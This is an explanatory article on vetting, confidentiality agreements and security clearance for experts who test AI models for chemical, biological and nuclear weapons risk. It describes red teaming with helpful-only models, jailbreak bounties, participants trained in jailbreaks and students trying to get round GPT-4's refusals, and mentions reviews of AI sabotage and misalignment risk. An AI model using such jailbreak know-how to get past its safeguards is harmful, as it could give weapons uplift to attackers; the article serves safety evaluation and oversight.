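# Vetting, confidentiality and security clearance of experts who test AI models for weapons risk

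## What experts do in hazardous AI evaluations, and what must be protected

Companies that build large AI models test them, usually before release, to find out whether they could help someone make or use a weapon. Most of these tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A hazardous evaluation is a test whose own tasks or answers could give such help. It relies on virologists, chemists, nuclear engineers and former intelligence officers to write the questions, attempt them, probe the model or grade the results. Because few people should see this material, the organisations that recruit these experts may vet them, bind them to confidentiality and limit what they can access. Some work also requires a security clearance, a government's decision that a person may see classified information.

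The results help a developer decide which safeguards a model needs before release. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) defines Amazon's threshold as a model that offers expert-level, interactive instruction, goes materially beyond public tools, and so enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. Anthropic uses two thresholds in the 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. A model crosses the lower threshold if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the handful of specialists a well-funded team would need for a novel weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed only the lower threshold. Developers often act without a firm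 answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several developers added safeguards in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop weapons.

Software can run some of these tests alone. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists automated tests, red teaming by experts, and trials that measure how much a model helps people as the three main methods. Automated tests are broad and repeatable, but they poorly simulate the back-and-forth through which a real person would misuse a model. Even an automated quiz needs people to write it and to supply a human score for comparison. A plausible plan can also contain errors that only a specialist would notice. Anthropic's reviewers found order-of-magnitude scaling errors in Mythos 5.1's advice, and figures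 that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward.

### Five roles

Task writers supply the questions and the correct answers. For one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), scientists with PhDs wrote out laboratory procedures they had used themselves, then planted realistic errors for the model to find. After independent experts reviewed the material, the set had 52 procedures and 156 questions. OpenAI wanted knowledge that is not on the internet, so it had to come from working experience. With the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, the company also built 60 unpublished questions that cover all five stages of creating a biological threat and focus on the points where a lack of hands-on knowledge would delay someone. Together with its answers, such a set comes close to listing the obstacles and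 how to overcome them.

Baseline test-takers attempt the same tasks without the model's help. Developers compare the model's score with theirs, which is called the expert baseline. On a virology troubleshooting test from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, 36 virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning line at 31%, an estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%. Two other baselines in OpenAI's system card come from groups of 19 and 12 scientists.

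Red teamers try to get harmful output or behaviour from a model. They often work with a helpful-only model, a research version that answers dangerous questions instead of refusing, because refusals hide what a model can do. On the Gryphon questions, Astra scored 63.33%, or 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, so its real ability lies somewhere between the two scores. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card of April 2026, Anthropic had more than a dozen experts work with a helpful-only version on catastrophic scenarios, from the first idea to the release of an agent. They then rated the model's help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave a 4.

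These panels are small. Three chemists rated Mythos 5.1. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a score of 0. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment from September 2026, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion about that model but objects that the conclusion relies too heavily on a few people, possibly fewer than ten.

Uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model, often deliberately recruit people who are not weapons experts. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest example here, in which Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights had 527 non-experts write attack plans for fictional scenarios. In the chemical, biological and radiological groups, participants needed at least one relevant college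 course but could not have finished a degree in the field. Some participants had only internet search, others had an unreleased model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. The model produced a material improvement only for radiological plans, after which Amazon changed the model and its content filters and tested again. Anthropic's trials for Mythos Preview used PhD biologists without weapons expertise. Twelve of them had 16 hours each and a helpful-only model to write laboratory protocols for a known virus. Their protocols contained an average of 4.3 critical failures out of 18 possible, compared with 6.6 for ten people using an older model.

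Graders judge what the model or the participants produced. In the Amazon study, 67 experts did this without knowing which plans involved a model. Two technical specialists and two specialists in terrorism or security operations read each plan, and more graders joined when the scores differed too much. The chemical part alone produced 182 plans for a pool of twelve technical experts, so each would have read about thirty if they shared the work evenly.

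| Role | Hazardous material the person sees | Contact with the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task writer | Own questions and answers; a peer reviewer also sees other people's | None needed |
| Baseline test-taker | Questions, sometimes only a part of the set, without the answer key | None |
| Red teamer | Whatever the model will reveal, and the plan built from it | Direct, often with a helpful-only version |
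| Uplift-study participant | One scenario and the participant's own plan; in the model group, the model's answers too | Only in the model group |
| Grader | Many finished plans or answers, and the scoring guide | None needed |

Experts who take a test to provide the human baseline may see very little sensitive material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test on pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential as weapons, and each expert who contributed to the human score answered their own subset of the questions. Red teamers and graders see much more, because a red teamer can steer the conversation anywhere and a grader compares dozens of attempts at the same problem.

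### Three things to protect

Hazardous knowledge is the most obvious thing to protect. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, coined the term "information hazard" for risks from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A forum summary of this typology, *Types of information hazards*, distinguishes data hazards (such as the genome of a lethal pathogen) from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough to create the risk, and attention hazards, where the risk comes from drawing attention to something already public. A test assembled entirely from published papers can therefore still be sensitive, because a reader can learn from the selection what matters. Since the definition covers true information, graders can also create a hazard by correcting a model's errors. Confident but wrong instructions are a poor guide for an attacker until an expert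 marks the mistake and writes the correction beside it.

Evaluators can screen people before they see the tasks, but they can also design tasks that remove much of the need for screening. Researchers often use benign proxy tasks, which are harmless but call for skills similar to those of a dangerous task. Bengio and colleagues give the example of culturing low-risk bacteria. Anthropic asked five teams to defend a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease, which tests whether a model can stand in for scarce expertise without asking anyone to plan an attack. SecureBio's virology test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The drawback of such tasks is that they measure the dangerous capability less directly. OpenAI concedes that one of its proxies, a prediction task about how coronaviruses enter cells, is less relevant to the threat than the design problem it stands for.

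The developer's secrets also need protection. People who test an unreleased model learn what a company is about to sell and how good it is. Unpublished test questions become less useful once they circulate, because a later model may be trained on them and then score well from memory. SecureBio received pre-release and helpful-only versions of GPT-6 Astra, so its staff knew things about the model that OpenAI's competitors did not. Companies protect such information by contract, chiefly through a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids the signer to reveal specified information. A company can take legal action against someone who breaks the contract, but it can't tell from a signed contract why that person wanted the job.

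State secrets belong to a government, and neither the company nor the expert can waive the rules on them. Bengio and colleagues point out that relevant data is often classified, particularly on how state actors use AI, and that a study of AI help with weapons might unintentionally break national security law or a weapons treaty. Governments control access to state secrets through security clearance, which even a strict NDA with a company cannot replace. A clearance also does not entitle its holder to see a company's model. Some evaluators can avoid state secrets by choosing a suitable task. For example, the nuclear scenario in Gupta and colleagues' study dealt with smuggling nuclear material, which people can plan and grade without knowing how a warhead works.

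A helpful-only model needs protection both as an unreleased product and as a source of dangerous answers. A company that treats it only as a trade secret may give access to anyone who signs a confidentiality agreement, while one that thinks only of the hazard may vet people carefully but forget to settle what they can publish.

### Four ways protection can fail

A participant may have bad intent. A red teamer with bad intent and a helpful-only model doesn't need to leak anything, because the harm begins when they read the answer. Large uplift studies face a different version of this problem because they recruit widely. Amazon's study invited more than 7,000 people, some of them through public mailing lists and social media, and over 2,000 registered. Staff vetted every registrant by hand against the study's entry criteria, which concern how much a person knows. Judging whether someone is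 trustworthy requires other evidence, such as criminal checks.

Honest experts can leak sensitive information through carelessness, for example by pasting a question into a public chatbot to check a detail or describing a striking answer to a colleague. Developers can make the same mistake in their published reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests, advises companies to leave sensitive details out of public documents, share those details with an independent body such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

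A thief may take the dataset even if every participant has behaved perfectly, so screening and contracts do little to prevent this. A stolen question set without answers would mostly reveal what the evaluators worry about. Graded plans, of which the Amazon study produced about 700, would be worse to lose because a reader could use the scores to find the most promising ones.

The fourth failure is aggregation, in which someone pieces together fragments that are harmless alone. Amazon's testers looked for it in the company's models, and *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) mentions two such exercises, one of them about purchases. People taking part in an evaluation can do it too. A participant learns little from one question about one laboratory step but a good deal from sixty questions across every stage, and two participants who compare notes can assemble what neither received. The natural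 defence is to give each person a small piece, which works for baseline test-takers but badly for graders like Amazon's, who had to see a whole plan to estimate whether it would succeed.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer invites Ana Ferreira, a Brazilian virologist at an American university, to grade 40 answers from an unreleased model. Before she sees any of them, the company confirms her identity and job, reviews her publications, runs a criminal record check and asks why she wants to take part.

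Ferreira then reviews the NDA. She works on related viruses, so she asks whether it could stop her from publishing her own research, and whether she may tell her department what she is doing. If the terms are too restrictive, she should decline, and the company will have to find another virologist with the same rare experience.

After she signs, the company opens an account that lets her read the answers but not download them. It gives her answers on two stages of the work and sends the rest to other graders. Her nationality also matters. She would count as a "US person" in many American studies if she were a permanent resident. If she were on a temporary visa, she would not, and the company's lawyers would have to ask whether showing her certain technical material amounts to an export to Brazil.

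She needs no clearance for this job, because the company wrote the tasks from open sources. If a government laboratory wanted her to compare the same answers with classified intelligence, it would need to clear her first, and her citizenship would normally prevent that. The laboratory would have to use a cleared virologist or skip the comparison.

Ferreira finds that one answer fails at a step she knows well, and she has to explain why on the scoring form. If she writes out the correct step, her comment will be more dangerous than the answer she is grading, so the company has told its graders to name the type of error and leave out the correction.

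## Screening participants before they see the tasks

A CV and a few technical questions mostly show whether an applicant has the right knowledge for an evaluation. Trustworthiness is much harder to establish, because a passport, a court record or a former supervisor's opinion concerns the past, while the worry is what the applicant will later do with the material they read.

### The checks, one by one

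Screening naturally starts with identity and expertise, because later checks are useless if the applicant has given someone else's name. SecureBio sought writers with at least a year of graduate-level laboratory research for a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. It also offered $200 to anyone who referred a specialist who then contributed at least five usable questions. Referrals bring in people whom a colleague knows, but the bonus depended on the quality of the questions and not on the specialist's character.

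In an uplift study with novices, the evaluator has to check that participants know little about the subject. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models helped 153 people carry out a harmless proxy for building a virus. The researchers admitted only people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) relied on its 57 participants' own accounts of their backgrounds. A lack of training is harder to verify than a degree, because no document proves that someone hasn't studied virology, and a paid study gives applicants a reason to play down what they know.

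A developer can screen participants itself or leave the screening to a contractor or recruitment firm. If the firm inspects the passport and the CV, the developer may see only a name on a list, and must then repeat the check or rely on the firm's.

Nationality is easy to establish from documents, and it can matter legally because of export controls. Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon's sign-up survey asked for citizenship as well as military and organisational affiliation. But nationality is a weak guide to intent. The US National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) cites an analysis of about 170 US citizens who committed espionage between 1947 and 2007. A citizens-only rule would have admitted all of them. The analysis covers no foreigners, so it can't show whether excluding them would have prevented any espionage.

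A developer or its contractor can order a criminal record check from a commercial screening company. The check shows convictions and sometimes pending charges, but nothing on a person whom the police have never caught or who has not yet done anything wrong.

References can reveal conduct that never led to a court case. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommends in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) speaking to previous employers and to the staff of the institution's biosafety committee instead of relying on letters. It also suggests searching public records of scientific misconduct, professional licences and bans on federal funding. Most of these checks require only time. They work best for people with a long employment history, so they are less useful for a 20-year-old student.

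No database lists conflicts of interest, so the evaluator has to ask participants about them. A chemist might consult for a rival developer, or have a contract that forbids outside paid work. SecureBio tells contributors to read the fine print of such contracts and offers to discuss other forms of acknowledgement if they cannot accept money. Funders can have conflicts too. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, two funders each had a representative on the advisory board that assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The funders were consulted on the trial's design but had no authority over it.

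Consent and ethics review come last, and they protect participants rather than protecting the public from them. An institutional review board (IRB), a committee that examines research on people, checks whether the study treats its participants fairly. Hong and colleagues used a commercial board, Advarra, and told recruits that they could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had spent. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) estimates that obtaining human-subject review, running the experiments and interpreting the results could take weeks to months, and developers may release a new model in that time.

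### The OpenAI and Gryphon study of January 2024

The most detailed published protocol is in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). It is nearly three years old and concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced. The paper describes an experiment with Gryphon Scientific on whether GPT-4 helped people find information about making biological threats. The two organisations recruited 50 experts with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone had internet access, and a randomly chosen half of each group also had GPT-4. The students used the ordinary version and the experts used a helpful-only version.

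OpenAI lists five precautions, which applied to all 100 people:

1. Every participant was a US person, meaning a citizen or permanent resident.
2. Every participant passed a criminal background check.
3. Everyone received training in dual-use research, confidentiality and the use of language models.
4. Everyone signed an NDA.
5. Everyone gave informed consent under the procedures of Gryphon's own IRB.

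Only the nationality rule and the criminal check could exclude someone based on evidence about their past. The other precautions are instructions or binding commitments for people the organisers have already decided to accept.

Gryphon ran the training. The part on dual-use research covered work with a beneficial purpose that others could misuse, with examples from drug development and language models. In the confidentiality part, trainers warned that even material from open sources could help an attacker. They told participants not to discuss the tasks, post anything about them, save what they produced or use a phone. OpenAI wrote the content for the part on language models, which explained how to get better answers and went through common jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), skills that participants could still use after the study.

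All 50 experts worked under stricter conditions, although only half used the helpful-only model. They came to a secure site, where staff confiscated their phones and a proctor watched their screens. OpenAI kept the helpful-only model behind an encrypted connection and allowed access only during the experiment. Gryphon's specialists gave each of the five tasks a different biological agent and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into one plan.

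OpenAI says it limited its sample to 100 participants because of concern about information hazards, as well as constraints on money and time. Each time a developer repeats such a test, another group of people learns more about biological threats, and other developers' tests add to the total. OpenAI therefore wanted as few participants as possible without compromising the results.

OpenAI's study may have had too few participants, and it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from GPT-4. Each comparison set 25 people against 25. By a standard calculation, a test of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if the difference is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, and OpenAI's correction for making many comparisons increased the difference needed. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students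 with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Security requirements also limited each participant to a single proctored session of five hours, when a real attacker could take months. The time limit probably mattered less than that difference suggests, at least on these tasks, because only two people ran out of time and the median participant finished in a little over three hours. OpenAI also switched off GPT-4's browsing and data analysis for security reasons. This may have mattered more, and OpenAI concedes that both tools could have made the model noticeably more useful.

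The arrangement of the two groups also made their results harder to compare. OpenAI reserved the helpful-only model for experts in the monitored room, so students had to use a model that sometimes refused, and some spent a good deal of time trying to get around its safeguards. The experts' larger gain could reflect their knowledge or the more compliant model. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25, which OpenAI attributes to how it recruited them.

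### What later programmes ask of applicants

Some recent programmes ask for much less, at least in public. OpenAI runs a bounty for universal jailbreaks in biology, which are single prompts that make a model answer every question in a set it should refuse. In August 2025, its *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) asked applicants for their affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) combined new applications with invitations to "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers". "Vetted" could mean a criminal check, or only that OpenAI's staff knew their work. The *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), announced in July, made the scheme a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

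| Programme | Evidence of knowledge | Nationality rule | Criminal check | What people sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Gryphon, 2024 | PhD and laboratory work for experts; one biology course for students | US persons only | Yes | NDA and informed consent |
| Hong and colleagues, trial in 2025 | At most two weeks of relevant laboratory work | None among the entry criteria | None among the entry criteria | Informed consent |
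| SecureBio, question writers | One year of graduate-level laboratory research | None mentioned | None mentioned | One document on privacy, pay and other terms |
| OpenAI, bounty of July 2026 | Affiliation and experience | None mentioned | None mentioned | NDA |

Programs may run checks after someone applies that their recruitment pages don't mention. There are also decent reasons to ask less of applicants. In the bounty, red teamers attack a model that the public can already use, so a malicious person gains little by applying, apart from seeing the test questions. SecureBio's writers supply knowledge they already have, and rejecting a writer with a criminal record would not take that knowledge away.

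The laboratory trial is a harder case because the AI companies' safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers, were off for the 77 people who had access to models. Hong and colleagues controlled the setting instead. Participants could use the models only on the study's devices, during four-hour sessions in the laboratory, and the researchers kept the chat logs. A participant could still have asked about something more dangerous than the assigned task, and the researchers could have found the request in the logs only after the model had answered.

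### How the FBI checks people who handle pathogens

American biologists have worked under a much larger screening system for over twenty years. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that hold especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, including the organisms that cause anthrax and smallpox. Before someone may have access to them, the FBI carries out a security risk assessment, an electronic search of government records. According to the programme's *Security Risk Assessments* page, a designated official at the laboratory first submits the person's name and receives an identifying number. The person fills in a form, which the official reviews and signs. The laboratory then posts the form with two fingerprint cards to an FBI unit in West Virginia. The programme, not the FBI, grants or refuses access based on the result.

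NSABB lists the legal grounds for refusing access. The law bars people convicted of, or under indictment for, a crime that carries more than a year in prison. It also bars fugitives, unlawful drug users, people who are in the country unlawfully and anyone with a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces. People who have been involuntarily committed to a mental institution are barred too, though voluntary treatment does not disqualify anyone. Nationals of countries that sponsor terrorism cannot have access unless they are permanent residents. The law also bars anyone a federal agency reasonably suspects of committing a terrorist offence, being knowingly involved with a violent organisation or working for a foreign power.

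Very few people fail the Federal Select Agent Program's screening. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had a current approval. The program granted 4,210 approvals during the year, but that figure includes renewals and counts some people more than once because they work at several institutions. The FBI identified 18 people whom the law barred. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had a serious conviction, three used drugs unlawfully, one was under indictment and one fell under the mental health rule. None was refused for suspected terrorism. All four people who appealed in 2024 lost.

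Older figures suggest that the records can be wrong. By 2009, according to the National Research Council, the programme had processed 31,349 applications and rejected 192. Of the 58 people who appealed, 22 won. Appeals could then correct only factual errors, so about one in nine rejections rested on a mistake.

NSABB took a refusal rate below 1% as a sign that laboratories weed out unsuitable people before they apply, or that the FBI check deters them from applying. The National Research Council noted that an overly lax check would produce the same figures, and that nobody could tell which explanation was true without knowing how many dangerous people had applied. The Council's reading seems better, and it applies equally to an AI developer that reports vetting everyone and rejecting hardly anyone.

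An AI developer could not use this system as it stands. The FBI runs the assessment for people who request access to regulated agents, and reading a model's answers about a virus does not count as access to the virus. The system also depends on follow-up. Approval now lasts three years, and in 2009 NSABB reported that the FBI received automatic notice when an approved person was arrested and had begun to recheck names about every six months. If these checks find a problem, the laboratory can end the scientist's access to the agents, but a red teamer will still remember the model's answers after an evaluator closes their account.

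### What vetting can predict

Both reports from 2009 followed the 2001 anthrax attacks, which screening had failed to prevent. Someone mailed anthrax spores to several people in the United States, and 22 people were infected, five of whom died. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was a longtime scientist at an Army laboratory, who died before prosecutors charged him. Officials then wanted to know whether better tests could identify such a person in advance.

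NSABB listed the qualities it would want in someone with access to pathogens, including sound judgment, a good attitude to safety rules and resistance to coercion, but it found few ways to measure them. Large debts or many foreign contacts might make a person easier to pressure, but they do not show that the person would give in. Credit checks seemed close to meaningless for a workforce that ranges from indebted graduate students to tenured professors. The board found little evidence that psychological tests, polygraphs or the other additional checks it considered would identify an insider threat, and it advised against a compulsory national programme based on them.

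The National Research Council reviewed the research on testing and similarly concluded that there was no "silver bullet" test. Integrity questionnaires predict ordinary misconduct at work, such as theft, but no study had linked them to the behaviour that matters for national security. Looking for mental illness would not help much either, since studies found it no more common among imprisoned terrorists than in the general population.

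The council's main difficulty with polygraph screening was that so few employees are spies. Suppose examiners give a fairly accurate polygraph test to 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. If they set the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If they set it so that only about 40 loyal employees fail, eight of the spies pass. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a more accurate test can reduce both.

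Both bodies put more faith in observing staff after they are hired. People who plan to do harm often show signs of it beforehand, and the National Research Council argued that trained colleagues and attentive managers could notice many of these signs. This advice suits a laboratory where people work side by side for years, but it suits AI evaluations less well, because a grader may work alone from home for a week and a participant in an uplift study may attend for an afternoon. A developer that keeps the same red teamers from one model to the next has a better chance of noticing a change in their behavior, but those few people also accumulate a lot of sensitive knowledge.

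The council also relayed a warning that an employer who introduces an honesty test may become complacent and remove the security cameras, and that theft may then go up. The equivalent mistake in an AI evaluation would be to let participants keep their phones because they have all passed a criminal record check.

### An invented calculation

Suppose 1,000 people apply to take part in an evaluation and one has bad intent. The organisers use a check that catches 30% of ill-intentioned people and wrongly rejects 2% of everyone else. Both percentages are made up, and nobody knows the true figures for any check that AI developers use. The table shows the average outcome.

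| | Harmless people | Ill-intentioned people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apply | 999 | 1 |
| Rejected | 19.98 | 0.3 |
| Admitted | 979.02 | 0.7 |

The organisers reject about 20 people, nearly all of them harmless. Someone who fails this check has only about a 1.5% chance of being dangerous, so a rejection should not be treated as grounds for suspicion later in a scientist's career. Among those admitted, the risk per person falls from 0.1% to about 0.071%. This drop of about 29% is slightly less than 30% because the check also removes some harmless people.

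That is a real gain, and it could be larger if the prospect of a check stops some people from applying. How much is lost depends on who the 20 are. Organisers can easily replace 20 students, but in a field with a few dozen qualified specialists, losing even one can be serious. The National Research Council pointed out that a replacement may not exist.

A smaller panel also lowers the risk. If the organisers pick 100 of the 1,000 applicants at random without any check, there is a 10% chance that the ill-intentioned person is among them. The chance is about 7% with the check, and 5% if they skip the check but pick only 50 people. On these numbers, halving the panel reduces the risk more than vetting does, which lends some support to OpenAI's decision to keep its sample small. But a panel of 50 would have left about a dozen people in each group of OpenAI's study, and the study was already too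 small to settle whether GPT-4 helped.

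## Nondisclosure agreements and the right to publish

Evaluators set out what vetted experts may disclose in a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), which the experts normally sign before seeing a task. The agreement also largely determines what everyone else learns from the test, because a clause that prevents experts from publishing a dangerous protocol can also prevent them from publishing an embarrassing score.

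### What an NDA covers

The published terms of OpenAI's biology bounty are very broad. In August 2025, OpenAI put all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under an NDA, and it used the same wording in April 2026. Completions are the model's answers. Findings presumably include failures, so a red teamer who attacks the model for a month without success can't publish that result either, even though it would be good news for the company.

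OpenAI has a good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret. The public can already use the model, so anyone who read the prompt could try it immediately. The clause on communications is harder to justify by the risk of misuse. OpenAI pays smaller awards for partial successes at its own discretion, and a red teamer who thinks a decision was unfair can't publish the correspondence as evidence.

Even the existence of an unreleased model can be confidential. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know what the model can do, when the tests take place and which developer built it, and they refer to it by a codename.

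OpenAI's announcements don't state how long the NDA lasts. A single end date would be a poor fit because different kinds of information stay sensitive for different lengths of time. A model's existence is secret only until its release. A jailbreak becomes much safer to publish once the company has fixed it and checked that it doesn't work on other models. Test questions stay valuable for as long as anyone uses them, and instructions for producing a pathogen stay dangerous indefinitely. A two-year term, for instance, would stop an expert from discussing a launch that was already public, then leave them free to publish the pathogen instructions.

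Commercial NDAs usually exempt whatever the signer already knew, worked out independently or could find in public. Ana Ferreira, the invented virologist who graded answers for a developer, needs these exemptions to keep publishing her own research. But the exemption for public material is a problem in a hazardous evaluation, because a set of tasks drawn entirely from published papers can be dangerous because of which papers were selected. A developer that reuses its ordinary commercial contract may leave the list of those papers unprotected.

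The announcements also do not mention penalties. In general, a company can ask a court for compensation or for an order against further disclosure. Compensation depends on what the company lost, so it is poorly suited to hazardous information. A leaked protocol may endanger the public but cost the developer much less than a leaked launch date. For a freelance expert, the more likely penalty is no longer being invited to test models. A company can impose this without going to court, and the prospect of it can discourage criticism that the contract allows.

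### Whom the secrecy protects

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything about the company's safety work. Some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. One document can contain both kinds of information. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause serious harm by undermining the people who use it. Anthropic showed METR the full report and made five redactions in the public version, four for intellectual property and one for public safety.

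Trade secrets and jailbreaks need to be kept from different people. A rival company must not see a trade secret, though an ordinary reader could do no harm with it. The public shouldn't have a jailbreak while it works, but a rival's safety team probably should, since the same trick may work on the rival's model. An NDA that treats both as "confidential information" forbids the red teamer to warn that team, which protects the company but puts the public at some risk. A better contract would list the two kinds separately, with different people allowed to receive each.

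Government institutes have sought a compromise on what evaluators publish. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators state explicitly what a test is for and which use of the model it represents. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the proposal, evaluators would state their intent and method clearly but withhold CBRN datasets and jailbreak details, both to prevent misuse and to keep the questions out of training data.

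### SecureBio's rules for redaction

AI developers use SecureBio's virology test before they release models. SecureBio has published the rules it follows in every model assessment. The rules build on AEF-1, a standard it helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the text of its public reports. It sometimes asks a company to cover its costs, but it takes no money that depends on the result, and each public report discloses whether it received funding.

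Before publication, SecureBio sends the report to the developer, which can point out confidential business information for redaction. SecureBio also withholds hazardous material. It decides what is hazardous by checking whether the material falls within the BioTIER refusal set, by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, or both. Developers may not redact a result to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding.

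A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether developers can remove bad findings from a report. Suppose one model in five has a serious problem and evaluators never miss it. If developers remove the bad findings, every report looks clean, and a reader should still put the chance of a serious problem at 20%. If developers aren't allowed to remove them, a clean report lowers that chance to zero. Real evaluators do miss things, so the chance would be above zero, but a clean report would still bring it below 20%.

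A developer could still remove a bad finding by calling it a trade secret, and sometimes the claim would be true. SecureBio therefore also commits to stating whether its redactions materially affect the conclusions. If they do, readers can't reconstruct the missing evidence, but they know to treat the remaining text with caution. Such a statement can be awkward to write, because if SecureBio disclosed that it had removed a model's answer about a particular stage of laboratory work, a reader could guess that the model had solved that stage.

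SecureBio doesn't give developers the solutions to its private tests, and it reports only summary scores, so that a company can't find the questions its model failed and train on them. Where public disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, which makes it harder for the company to quote a finding out of context.

### What Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment

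METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how such terms work when the evidence is very sensitive, though it does not concern weapons. METR wanted to know how much Anthropic's own models were speeding up the company's AI research. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR's staff interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR accepts no payment for such work, though developers give it free use of their models.

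METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing their contents.

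The terms did allow published criticism. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes how the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report differed. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up above two plausible. Without an outside reader of both versions, nobody outside the company would have known how much doubt the public wording omitted.

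Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under a much harsher contract, which let Anthropic redact any part of the review or veto it altogether. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, they based the review solely on the company's internal risk report, while the November team saw data on training and unreleased models. The amount of redaction probably depended more on how much METR had seen than on who held a veto. If that's right, evaluators who get better access should expect to publish a smaller share of what they learn.

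| Arrangement | What the developer can keep from the public | What the evaluator can disclose about redactions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Prompts, answers, findings and correspondence | Not stated |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Any part of the review, or all of it | The reviewers reported that there were none |
| METR, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether findings depended on them |
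| SecureBio's principles | Confidential business information, but not poor results | Whether they materially affect the conclusions |

SecureBio's rules would probably have allowed most of the November redactions. Information that could speed up a competitor is a standard example of confidential business information, and the ban on hiding unfavourable findings applies only to redactions made for that purpose. The rules would have required a statement about how the redactions affected the conclusions, which METR supplied anyway. These statements are informative because they differ between reports. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR could report that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise.

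### Can anyone check the experts?

Someone who has signed an NDA can't show outsiders the evidence, and without it outsiders can't tell a sound judgment from a poor one. Cotra (2026) made a similar complaint in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, before METR's assessment came out. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, about the risk that people lose control of AI. Researchers in that field have no settled methods, so Cotra doubts that society can build safety standards on judgments it can't inspect. METR's report supports this concern, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Weapons evaluations have the same problem on a smaller scale. When three chemists rated Claude Mythos 5.1 and one disagreed sharply with the other two, a reader would have needed the chemists' reasons to decide whom to believe.

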